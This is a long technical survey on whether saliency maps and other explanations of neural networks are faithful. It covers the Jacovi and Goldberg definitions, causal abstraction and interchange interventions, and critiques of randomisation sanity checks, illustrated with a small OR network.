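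For Integrated Gradients, the gradient and Shapley values, the contrastive attribution is one pointwise attribution minus the other. Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero at the end, so subtracting one finished map from another generally gives a different result from applying Grad-CAM to the difference between the two outputs.

Elisha and colleagues also propose four metrics that measure how the scores of the relevant classes or groups change as the highlighted pixels are blacked out. They tested ten pairings of explanation method and network type, on four architectures and three image datasets. Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA) came first on all four metrics. IIA scored 25.07 on questions such as "sports car and not convertible", with ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50 network, compared with 22.64 for Grad-CAM and 13.48 for Integrated Gradients.

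These rankings call for some caution because three of the four authors also helped develop IIA. When IIA came only third on an older contrastive metric, they took this as evidence that the metric was flawed. They may be right, and disagreement between metrics is itself a problem, but the result could equally count against IIA. They also infer from the higher scores on the group metrics that groups are easier to explain than single classes, but the metrics measure different quantities, so the comparison doesn't establish that. The taxonomy is useful regardless of the scores, because users must state the question before judging the map.

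### What the notation does not guarantee

An explanation method takes the model M as an argument, but the model need not affect the result. For example, the function E(M, λ) = x, which returns the input photograph for every network, fits the definition. So does an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a photograph without using any network, and its output can look like a convincing saliency map. Gradient times input is a less extreme case, because one of its two factors is the photograph itself.

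Dependence on the model isn't enough either. If a function returned the first thousand weights of the network, its output would change whenever those weights changed, but it wouldn't explain why the score for "husky" was high. A definition of faithfulness therefore has to specify which facts about the model an explanation must get right.

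## What does it mean for an explanation to be faithful to a model?

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They found no agreed answer to what that process is or how to compare an explanation with it, and researchers had mostly invented their own tests. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, surveyed the formulas in this literature and found that researchers also use different names for the same property, which one paper may call robustness and another stability or even fidelity, the usual synonym for faithfulness.

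### Faithfulness and plausibility

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge will rely on reasons that had no part in the prediction.

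An explanation can help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose heat maps highlight random content words when the prediction is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighted text had no special influence on the model.

They conclude that tests of faithfulness shouldn't rely on people's opinions of an explanation or on the words that human annotators marked as important, because both reflect what people expect the model to do. They add that anyone who could judge faithfulness by eye would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. This is right for large networks but not for the OR network.

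Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same standard to models that are supposedly readable by design, the kind Rudin recommends. Attention weights set how much a language model draws on each word when it processes another. Some researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on them.

### Three assumptions behind the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the existing tests:

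- The model assumption: two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. A method is then unfaithful if it explains two such models differently. An explanation that makes predictions of its own, such as a decision tree, is unfaithful if those differ from the model's.
- The prediction assumption: a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method is then unfaithful if its explanations differ a lot between inputs that barely differ and get nearly the same output.
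- The linearity assumption: some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent of each other. A heat map can then be faithful, and a test can erase the highlighted parts to see whether the decision changes.

Jacovi and Goldberg report these assumptions without endorsing them, and the OR network raises problems for all three. The one-unit and two-unit versions compared earlier compute the same scores on non-negative inputs by different steps, so the model assumption holds only if "reasoning" means the function rather than the mechanism. The prediction assumption is a problem because the similar inputs (0.49, 0.49, 1) and (0.51, 0.51, 1) get similar scores, 0.98 and 1, but have very different gradients, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0), and both gradients are correct. The linearity assumption fails because turning x1 off lowers the score by 1 if x2 is off and by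 nothing if x2 is on. So a method can fail a test based on one of these assumptions without being wrong about the model.

Researchers mostly used the assumptions to show by counterexample that some method was unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg expect researchers to keep finding such counterexamples indefinitely, because an explanation is an approximation that loses information, so it must be wrong on some inputs. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose measuring degrees of faithfulness instead. A method might be faithful enough for classifying film reviews but not for answering questions, or faithful enough in one region of the input space but not in others.

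Their argument works for explanations that stand in for the model, such as LIME's linear fit, but not for all explanations, because an explanation can leave information out without getting anything wrong. For example, "x3 never affects the score" is true of the OR network at every input, though it leaves out almost everything about the network. There is still a good case for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because a person choosing between methods needs to know how far off each one usually is, and where. Jacovi and Goldberg left it to others to define the scale.

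### What readers take the explanation to mean

Later that year, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, described a problem that a better scale wouldn't fix. They studied text classifiers in which a selector picks some words and a predictor receives only those words. Researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor provably has no other input.

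But the selector processes the whole text, so it may determine the answer itself. It could then encode the answer in the positions of the words it picks, for example by picking words near the start for "positive" and near the end for "negative", and the predictor could ignore what the words mean. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation. To see whether it could happen, they trained another network to guess a classifier's decisions from the positions of the picked words alone. For one published system, the guesses were right 69% of the time on film reviews, where chance is 50%, and 41% on news topics, where chance is 25%. On a third dataset they were no better than chance. As Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge, this shows only that the positions carry information about the answer, not that the predictor uses it.

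The selected words can also look sensible without being what determined the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg invent a review whose writer found a film about the history of Iran interesting but was disappointed that it was so short. Suppose the selector classifies the review as negative because of the word "Iran", and then passes only "disappointed" to the predictor. The predictor did use "disappointed", but replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would have changed the decision.

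They think the problem is that readers infer their own causal chain from an explanation and attribute intentions to the model. Someone who sees highlighted words may assume that the model first summarised the text and then decided. So they split the requirement in two. An explanation method is faithful if it accurately describes causal information about the decision, and it is aligned if the model also behaves as readers infer from the explanation.

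The proposed remedy is to predict from the full text first, then pick words and check that those words alone produce the same prediction. A reader can safely treat the words as evidence for the decision, but not as all the evidence.

Rizzo and colleagues add that alignment applies only to interpretations, not to the raw evidence. An engineer who knows the formula could therefore have an aligned interpretation of a heat map, while a patient who doesn't know it could have a misaligned interpretation of the same map.

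### Two causal relations

There are two causal relations a faithful explanation might need to have with its model. One is model dependence, which means that the model is a cause of the explanation. If someone changes M, for example by replacing its weights, and keeps λ fixed, E(M, λ) changes. Randomisation tests, described later, measure model dependence.

The second sense of faithfulness is causal accuracy, which means that the explanation's causal claims are true. If the explanation attributes the score to x1, altering x1 should change the score as the explanation implies. The same goes for claims about the network's internal parts.

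An explanation can depend on the model without being true of it, and the reverse is also possible. A method could use the network's weights to seed a random number generator and return the random numbers as a heat map. The map would change with every model, but it would show which pixels matter only by luck. Another method could ignore its arguments and always return the sentence "x3 never affects the score". This is true of the OR network, as changing x3 confirms, but the method would return the same sentence for a network that simply outputs x3, where it is false.

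A single explanation can be causally accurate even if the method that produced it is useless. To be useful, a method must give accurate explanations for many models. If no single explanation is true of all of them, the method's output must depend on the model.

Testing causal accuracy requires a more exact criterion. Four proposed definitions of faithfulness lead to different conclusions, even about the OR network.

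### Reproducing the outputs

Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, start from what a reader could work out. They define a surrogate s as a function that turns an explanation into a predicted output. A method is completely faithful if the surrogate reproduces the model's output on every input. Otherwise, the error measures how unfaithful it is:

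error = ∫ d(M(x), s(E(x))) dx

The function d measures how far apart two outputs are. Kumar and Ahuja want the surrogate s to be as simple as possible, because it represents the calculation a reader must do to get from the explanation to the prediction. Without that restriction, a method could return the input photograph as its explanation, use the network itself as s, and match the network's output exactly.

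Requiring simplicity still leaves problems. An explanation that repeats the model's output requires no calculation and reproduces the output perfectly, much like Wolf and colleagues' g(x, y) = y. The definition also ignores mechanism, so the one-unit formula counts as a perfect account of the two-unit network on non-negative inputs. And it excludes the true statement "x3 never affects the score", because nobody could work out the score from that statement.

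Attributions don't fit the definition easily because, as Subhash and colleagues note, they don't make predictions by themselves. A common workaround is to keep the top features, reset the rest to a baseline and run the model on the result, which makes the model its own surrogate.

### Swapping internal states

A stricter criterion comes from causal abstraction, a theory that Atticus Geiger and colleagues have applied to neural networks. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes its use in mechanistic interpretability, the field that looks for human-readable algorithms inside trained networks. The explanation consists of an algorithm with named variables and a map from each variable to a part of the network.

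The test is called an interchange intervention:

1. Run the network on one input, the source, and record the value of the part where the variable is supposed to be.
2. Run the network on another input, the base, but overwrite that part with the recorded value.
3. Make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the outputs.

If the outputs agree for every variable and every pair of inputs, the algorithm and the network are perfectly aligned.

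In the one-unit OR network, we can leave out x3 because it has no effect. The algorithm has one variable, "neither", which is true when x1 and x2 are both off. It outputs 0 if "neither" is true and 1 otherwise. "Neither" naturally corresponds to the ReLU unit, which outputs 1 when both features are off and 0 otherwise. With base (1, 1) and source (0, 0), the swap changes the unit from 0 to 1, and the score falls from 1 to 0. In the algorithm, the same swap makes "neither" true, and the output is also 0. The network and the algorithm also agree on all the other pairs of base and source.

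The two-unit network has the units a = ReLU(x1 + x2) and b = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), and its score is a − b. A different algorithm fits this network. It counts how many features are on and subtracts 1 if both are. The count corresponds to a, and "both" corresponds to b. The table compares this algorithm with the "neither" algorithm, in which "neither" corresponds to a.

| Base | Source | Unit swapped | Network's score | Count algorithm | "Neither" algorithm |
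|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | a | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | a | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | a | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | b | 2 | 2 | No variable in b |

The count algorithm passes and the "neither" algorithm fails, although both compute OR perfectly without interventions. The count algorithm would fail on the one-unit network, because the algorithm outputs 2 when the count is 2 and "both" is switched off, while swaps in that network produce only 0 or 1. Interchange interventions can therefore distinguish two networks that have the same perfect surrogates.

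Whether an explanation passes depends on its location as much as on its algorithm. "Neither" passes on the two-unit network if its location is a and b together, because swapping the whole layer produces the source's score. Méloux and colleagues also point out that passing every swap is not enough for causal abstraction proper, which requires the explanation to account for all the network's states and to give a causal justification for anything it leaves out.

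### Matching every layer

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps also match. An explanation is explanatorily faithful over a data distribution to the extent that the values it gives for each layer closely match the model's activations. They assume that each trained network contains an ideal explanation of its own behaviour, which they call the ur-explanation, and that researchers try to recover it.

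The one-unit formula is behaviourally but not explanatorily faithful to the two-unit network. At (1, 1) its hidden value is 0, whereas the network's are 2 and 1. "Neither" would still pass an interchange test when its location is the whole layer, because the map lets one coarse variable stand for several units. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's formula has no such translation step, which is in tension with their view that good explanations compress what they explain.

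The formula can also accept explanations that an intervention would show to be wrong. Suppose x2 always equals x1 in the data, and someone explains unit a of the two-unit network as "twice x1" and unit b as "ReLU of twice x1 minus 1". The explanation matches every activation on the data. But if x2 is set to 0 while x1 stays at 1, a is 1, not 2. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would presumably reject this explanation, since they also require its causal structure to match the model's at each stage, but the formula doesn't include that requirement.

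A full printout of the network's calculation for an input matches the network perfectly at every layer. They call this the straightforward explanation and admit that it is neither concise nor illuminating, so even perfect faithfulness doesn't guarantee understanding.

### Predicting what an intervention will do

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define faithfulness relative to a set of interventions and a tolerance ξ. An attribution is faithful if it meets two conditions:

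- Agreement: for every intervention in the set, |actual change in the score − change predicted from the attribution| ≤ ξ.
- Validity: the model's training covered the altered states that the interventions create, or explicitly prepared the model for them.

For the OR network at (1, 1, 1), Integrated Gradients and the gradient are faithful to different sets of interventions. Suppose training covered all inputs of 0 and 1, and an attribution is read as a prediction that setting some features to 0 lowers the score by the sum of their numbers. The Integrated Gradients attribution, (1/2, 1/2, 0), correctly predicts the effect of setting both x1 and x2 to 0, but is off by 1/2 when only one of them is set to 0. The gradient, (0, 0, 0), is correct when only one of them is set to 0 and off by 1 when both are.

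No attribution gets all of these removals right, because the numbers for x1 and x2 would each have to be 0 and also add up to 1. The best compromise is (1/3, 1/3, 0), which is off by 1/3 in all three cases. Measuring this error gives Jacovi and Goldberg's degrees of faithfulness an exact meaning, but only once someone has chosen the interventions.

The validity condition conflicts with interchange interventions. When a takes its value from (1, 0) and b keeps its value from (1, 1), both units are at 1, a combination that no input of 0s and 1s produces. The general condition excludes this swap unless training prepared the network for it. Madsen and colleagues' working rule for hidden variables is that edits stay within the observed range. It would probably allow the swap, since each unit separately takes the value 1.

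Validity also makes faithfulness depend on the model's training data. The same attribution might count as faithful to one network but not to another with identical weights and different training data. This will seem strange to someone who thinks of faithfulness as a relation between an explanation and a model. Validity is required because a network's response to unfamiliar inputs may reveal little about how it handles normal ones.

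Madsen and colleagues argue that post-hoc methods can't guarantee both agreement and validity for a model trained only to predict. Gradients can fail agreement because a model's output may respond differently to a tiny change than it does when a feature is removed. SHAP can fail validity when its replacement values are unlike anything in the training data. Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which built its own language model, Steerling-8B, to satisfy their criteria. The criteria unsurprisingly favour that approach, but they could still be good ones.

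Whether an attribution's numbers are accurate is a separate question from whether its labels are. If an internal variable labelled "sports" also carries hidden information about gender, the attribution may correctly predict the effect of every intervention on that variable while the label misleads the reader.

### Is there only one correct description?

Talk of "the" mechanism or "the" ur-explanation assumes that there is one correct description. Méloux and colleagues tested this assumption by training a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and enumerating candidate explanations. They found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that reproduce its answers perfectly when run alone. On average, each circuit could be consistently read as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways. They also tried two candidate algorithms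 and found 159 ways to locate one or the other in the network with a perfect interchange score.

Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates.

Some of this multiplicity is harmless. In the two-unit OR network, the count algorithm and the "neither" algorithm can both be perfectly aligned, but "neither" is just a coarser description of the same process. Méloux and colleagues accept that explanations at different levels of abstraction don't conflict, and tried to hold the level fixed. But they treat any difference in location as a conflict, so a circuit and the same circuit with one idle connection added count as two explanations. Their totals therefore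 probably overstate how much the explanations disagree.

Other cases are real conflicts. Suppose a network has two identical units, each computing ReLU(1 − x1 − x2). The network's score is 1 minus the sum of their outputs, and it outputs "on" when the score is above 1/2. With either unit removed, the network still gives the right answer on every input of 0s and 1s. Each unit alone is therefore a perfect circuit, and two researchers could credit different units with the same behaviour.

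Under a stricter criterion, only the description with both units qualifies. When x1 and x2 are both off, deleting either unit changes the score from −1 to 0, so there is no causal justification for leaving either one out. Méloux and colleagues consider full causal abstraction a promising direction for this reason. They are less hopeful about preferring the smallest circuit, which didn't single out one explanation in their experiments and would leave a tie here.

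One can also argue that an explanation need not be unique, as long as it lets people predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations assume different underlying entities but make the same predictions. The comparison works only if the rival explanations are interchangeable in practice. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which builds on their work, reports that its rival circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so for those circuits, at least, it matters which one a researcher picks.

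Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend uniqueness with a version of the "no miracles" argument for scientific realism. They argue that if an explanation successfully predicts the activations at every layer, and those activations play the right causal role, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation didn't roughly match the ur-explanation. This supports the claim that a successful explanation is approximately right, but it doesn't show that only one explanation can succeed. They state uniqueness in the conclusion of their appendix on the subject but don't derive it. The XOR results are evidence against uniqueness, although Méloux and colleagues mostly matched units to two-valued logic gates, which is less strict than matching the activations themselves.

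It is also unclear how far results from such tiny networks carry over to larger ones. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. They grant that large language models may be different, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale needs to show why.

The objection is strongest against claims to have found the mechanism behind a score. It is much weaker against claims about inputs and outputs, and most attributions are claims of this kind once someone has spelled out what the numbers predict. For example, "changing x3 never changes the score" is true of the OR network however one describes its internal workings.

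## Does the explanation change when the model changes?

A direct check of model dependence is to change M, keep λ fixed and compare the two explanations. Adebayo and colleagues turned this into a standard procedure by replacing a network's learned weights with random numbers, a drastic change to M. A network with random weights classifies no better than chance. If a method returns the same map for it as for the trained network, the map can't show anything the network learned.

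### Random weights and random labels

Weight randomisation comes in two versions. In both, the top layer is the one nearest the output.

- Cascading randomisation replaces the weights of the top layer with random numbers, then those of the next layer down as well, and continues until no learned weights remain. The tester computes a new map after each step.
- Layer-by-layer randomisation replaces the weights of one layer at a time and leaves the others as they were after training. This shows which layers the map depends on.

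Label randomisation keeps the training procedure the same but shuffles the training labels, so a picture of a 3 may be labelled 7. The tester trains a new network until it predicts the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training examples. The network can only do this by memorising, and it performs at chance on new images. The tester then compares this network's maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of medical scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If an explanation stays the same after such a shuffle, it can't have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

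They ran the weight tests on Inception v3, a large image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and randomised its weights in 17 steps. They also ran these tests on two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes). They ran the label test only on the small networks.

Besides looking at the maps, they measured similarity in four ways:

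- Rank correlation with signs puts the pixels of each map in order of value and compares the orders. It is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.
- Rank correlation without signs does the same after taking absolute values, so strong evidence for a class and strong evidence against it count as equally important.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the maps patch by patch, using the average, the spread and the covariance of the pixel values.
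- The histogram-of-gradients (HOG) measure records which way the edges run in each block of the map and correlates the two records.

Adebayo and colleagues calibrated these measures by comparing real maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with pure noise. All four measures gave values within 0.005 of zero, so a similarity well above zero after randomisation needs an explanation other than chance.

### Which methods passed

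The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the weight test on every network, and Adebayo and colleagues reported that the maps from these two methods did not change however many layers they randomised. For example, when they applied guided backpropagation to a network that estimates a child's age from skeletal X-rays, the map for the trained network was virtually indistinguishable from the map for one with completely random weights.

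Part of this result came from a programming error. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) obtained different maps for guided backpropagation and confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the maps identical when the early layers were random. The corrected finding is that guided backpropagation largely ignores the later layers, but not the whole network. In their 2024 review, Wang and colleagues still repeat the stronger claim that the method is independent of the model's parameters.

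Whether Integrated Gradients and gradient times input appear to respond to changes in the model depends on the measure. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of Inception v3, the outline of a bird was still visible in both methods' maps, and similarity stayed high on measures that ignore signs or compare structure. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. In the label test, the digits also remained visible, but the signs of the attributions changed.

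Multiplying by the input explains this. If the gradient is pure noise, the product is still zero wherever the pixel is zero and tends to be large where the pixel is large, so its size follows the image while its sign is random. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied one image by two unrelated sets of random numbers, and the products looked alike. The effect is strongest on MNIST, where the whole background is zero.

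*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites a note by Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, who found that the method passes the randomisation test when the test keeps the signs of the attributions. That seems the right way to judge the method, since the signs are part of what it returns. But many users see only a heat map of absolute values, and they could easily mistake a randomised network's map for the trained network's. Some of the similarity between the maps is legitimate, because a black pixel should get zero against a black baseline whatever the network.

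The choice of measure also affects the result for Grad-CAM. Adebayo and colleagues counted Grad-CAM as passing, but on Inception v3 its SSIM stayed in the same high cluster as those of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's maps are coarse and smooth, which probably keeps their SSIM high whatever the weights are.

### The edge detector

An edge detector uses no model and no training data, so it would fail every randomisation test. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps of the same photographs and found a striking resemblance, especially to guided backpropagation and its variants. The edges usually belong to the object the network names, so a person can see a bird in the map and conclude that the map explains the answer "bird". Adebayo and colleagues describe this as a risk of confirmation bias.

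Edges can appear even in a true gradient. "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" shows this with a very simple network. The network slides one 3 by 3 filter over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The derivative for a pixel depends on which of the nine filter positions that overlap it are active. In a region of uniform brightness, either all nine are active or none are, so neighbouring pixels get the same derivative. At an edge, some positions are active and others aren't, so the derivative takes other values. This effect comes from the way a convolutional network is built, so the edges show up even when the filter is random.

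So an explanation can depend on the architecture without depending on the learned weights. Such an explanation could still be informative about the architecture, as Adebayo and colleagues point out, but it would be useless for checking whether training had gone wrong.

### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out what guided backpropagation computes in a network with random weights. Their network has one convolutional layer with N random filters, a ReLU, and a final layer of random weights. Consider a single patch y of the image. The signal that reaches it on the backward pass is

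Σ h(vᵢ) × wᵢ, summed over the filters i that are active on y

Here wᵢ is the filter and vᵢ is the weight that connects it to the score. h(vᵢ) is vᵢ for the plain gradient and max(vᵢ, 0) for guided backpropagation, because guided backpropagation blocks negative signals.

1. A filter is active on y only if wᵢ · y is positive, so every active filter points at least slightly in the direction of y.
2. In all other directions the random filters are as likely to point one way as the other, and with many filters these parts cancel. The average active filter therefore points along y.
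3. Under guided backpropagation all the multipliers are positive or zero, so the sum also points along y, and the method redraws the patch.
4. Under the plain gradient, the multipliers are positive and negative equally often. The contributions along y cancel as well, and only noise remains.

Together, the redrawn patches approximately reproduce the photograph, whichever class the user asks about. Larger patches need more filters for the cancellation to work. A random convolutional network with 256 filters, each covering 7 by 7 pixels, produced a recognisable cat. A fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, each receiving the whole image, produced only noise. Even with 70,000 units and a smaller image, a fully connected network did not match a convolutional network with 64 filters.

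After training, guided backpropagation redraws only part of the image, because the network's early filters respond mostly to edges and patches without edges drop out. But the map still barely depends on the class, because the signals sent back from different units of the first fully connected layer are almost the same, as Nie and colleagues found in VGG-16, a standard image classifier. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed.

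Nie and colleagues also loaded trained weights up to a chosen layer and left the later layers random. Once the convolutional layers were trained, the guided backpropagation map was almost the same whether the fully connected layers were trained or random. This agrees with the corrected version of the randomisation result. The method depends on learned weights, but mainly on those used to filter the image and much less on those used to choose between classes.

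### Why other modified methods lose the class

Sixt and colleagues found that other methods behave like guided backpropagation. They tested a family of methods that replace the gradient with another quantity on the backward pass. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), for example, starts with the score and divides it among the units of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed, then repeats this down to the pixels. In one popular version, each unit passes its amount only to the units in the layer below that contributed positively.

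Dividing in this way is equivalent to multiplying by one matrix per layer, and in the positive-only version none of these matrices has a negative entry. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, a long product of such matrices converges to a matrix of rank one. A rank-one matrix maps every vector to a multiple of the same vector, so the later layers can then change only the overall scale and sign of the map.

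This can happen quickly. For example, suppose every layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its amount to the unit directly below it and 40% to the other unit in the layer below.

| Layers passed | Starting from "cat" | Starting from "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| 1 | 60 / 40 | 40 / 60 |
| 2 | 52 / 48 | 48 / 52 |
| 3 | 50.4 / 49.6 | 49.6 / 50.4 |

After three layers the explanations of "cat" and "dog" are almost identical. Negative shares can prevent this. If each unit passed 150% to the unit below and −50% to the other, the total would still be 100%, but the difference between the two units would double at every layer.

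To measure the effect in real networks, Sixt and colleagues replaced the signal at a late layer with two different random vectors, passed both back through the network, and measured the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. They tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 (a deeper image classifier) and a small six-layer network. For nearly all the modified methods, the similarity reached at least 0.99. The exceptions were DeepLIFT and a version of LRP that is equivalent to gradient times input in common ReLU networks. When Sixt and colleagues stopped DeepLIFT from letting positive and negative contributions influence each other, its results also converged, as the theory predicts.

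The theorem doesn't cover every method that failed. Guided backpropagation applies a ReLU to the signal, which isn't a matrix multiplication, so Sixt and colleagues rely on the analysis by Nie and colleagues for that method. For PatternAttribution, they had only partial theory backed by measurements.

Their most damaging evidence comes from a test that leaves the trained network unchanged. They compared each method's map for the correct class with its map for a randomly chosen class. The SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. For a photograph of a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel, the positive-only version of LRP gave practically the same map for both classes. That map wouldn't help a user understand why the network predicted "cat" rather than "spaniel".

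Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed because the usual test images contain a single object, so a map that doesn't depend on the class still highlights the right object. They add that this may do little harm in some applications, such as brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, where low-level features are enough to predict the disease and there is no other object to confuse with it.

### Does the task decide the result?

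Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accept that an explanation must depend on the model but doubt that the experiments showed which methods meet this requirement. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A random network that responds to shapes at all could therefore produce a map of the digit, which is also what a correct map for the trained network should show. The two maps would then match even if the method were perfectly sensitive to the model.

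They express this as a causal graph with four variables: the task T, the model M (trained or random), the image X and the saliency map S.

- T → M, because the trained model depends on the task it learned.
- T → X, because the test images come from the same task.
- M → S and X → S, because the method computes the map from the model and the image.

The effect of interest runs along M → S. But M and S are also connected through the back-door path M ← T → X → S, which could make them vary together, or appear not to, for reasons unrelated to that effect. The standard remedy is to compute the effect separately for each task and average. In the notation used here, with M_t for the model trained on task t and M′ for the random one:

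effect(x) = Σ over tasks t of P(t | x) × [E(M_t, λ) − E(M′, λ)]

The original experiments used only natural tasks such as "name the digit". Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks for which they knew what a correct map should look like and expected a random network to produce a different one.

- They erased the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to detect the erasure.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit.
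- They put two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only pictures from one group of classes determined the label. The network reached an accuracy of about 77%.

On all of these tasks, the guided backpropagation map of the trained network differed visibly from that of the random one. In the tasks with two objects, the trained network's map also highlighted the right object. The plain gradient did only as well, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason from these tests to prefer it.

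Their graph doesn't quite justify the word "confounding", because the original test compares two maps of the same image, and holding X fixed already blocks the path through X. The task still matters, simply because "the trained model" is a different model for each task. The size of the effect therefore varies with the task, and a null result on digit-naming may not carry over to other tasks. This is enough to support their main conclusion that researchers shouldn't rule out a method based on a few natural tasks.

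Yona and Greenfeld's examples also don't answer Nie and Sixt's criticism of guided backpropagation. In the paired pictures, the picture from the second group never determines the label, so the convolutional layers can learn to filter it out, and guided backpropagation does depend on those layers. A harder test would show two objects that the network has learned to recognise and request an explanation for each in turn. The positive-only version of LRP failed this test on the image of a cat and a spaniel. Yona and Greenfeld also present example maps rather than similarity scores over many images, which shows that the maps can change but not how reliably they do.

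### Why a good explanation might score badly

Binder and colleagues started with two kinds of test that gave contradictory results. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three network designs, guided backpropagation did worse than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients under cascading randomisation. They then ran an occlusion test, which blurs a map's highest-ranked patches and records how far the model's score falls. On this test, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the same three gradient methods.

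They trace part of the contradiction to the similarity measure. For two maps A and B, one factor of SSIM is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. For identical maps the factor is 1. If either map is noise, the expected covariance is zero and the factor shrinks to C / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C), which is close to zero when the maps have much contrast. Binder and colleagues prove that, if negative covariances are excluded, nothing scores lower than uncorrelated maps. A method that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator would therefore get an excellent score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so some of their success in these tests may come from noise and not from sensitivity to the model.

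Their other argument concerns the randomised network itself, in which the lower layers φ stay as they were and the upper layers g become random. If φ doesn't respond to a feature, the network can't respond to it, whatever g is. A faithful explanation should therefore give that feature zero both before and after randomisation, and these shared zeros make the two explanations more similar.

The OR network makes the point in miniature. At (0, 0, 0) its gradient is (1, 1, 0). If we replace the weight of −1 on the ReLU unit with a random number r, the network becomes

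f(x1, x2, x3) = 1 + r × ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

and the gradient becomes (−r, −r, 0). After taking absolute values and scaling the largest to 1, the map is (1, 1, 0) for every r except 0. The true gradient would fail a test based on such maps, although it describes each of these networks correctly. In all of them x3 has no effect and the other two features have equal effects.

Strong responses also tend to survive randomisation. Suppose one group of units in φ has activations at least ten times as large as those of another group of the same size, and both feed into a unit with random weights. Binder and colleagues' theorem implies that, when the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group contributes more in at most about 3% of random draws. So the regions that excited the lower layers will usually still dominate the output, and a good map will keep highlighting them. The theorem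 covers a single unit, and the evidence that it extends to whole networks is empirical.

Randomising weights affects some architectures even less. ResNets have skip connections, which copy a layer's input and add it to the output, so a signal can bypass the layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the top of a ResNet, the 1,000 class logits still correlated clearly with the original ones. The LRP map also barely changed, and only in the part that had passed through the random weights. Because the network still behaved much as before, an entirely different map would have been wrong.

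This defence gets weaker as more layers are randomised. Once every layer is random, φ contains nothing learned, and a close match between the maps has to come from the photograph or the architecture. The defence also doesn't help a method that returns the same map for two different classes in the trained network, where nothing has been randomised. Five of the paper's six authors also helped to introduce LRP, so they had a stake in the outcome, but that doesn't affect the algebra of SSIM.

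The occlusion result also needs careful interpretation. Binder and colleagues admit that blurring makes images partly implausible, just as randomising makes models implausible. And if a photograph has one main object, a method that highlights the object's edges regardless of class could find patches whose removal lowers the score. The tests do give different results, but that difference alone doesn't show which test to believe.

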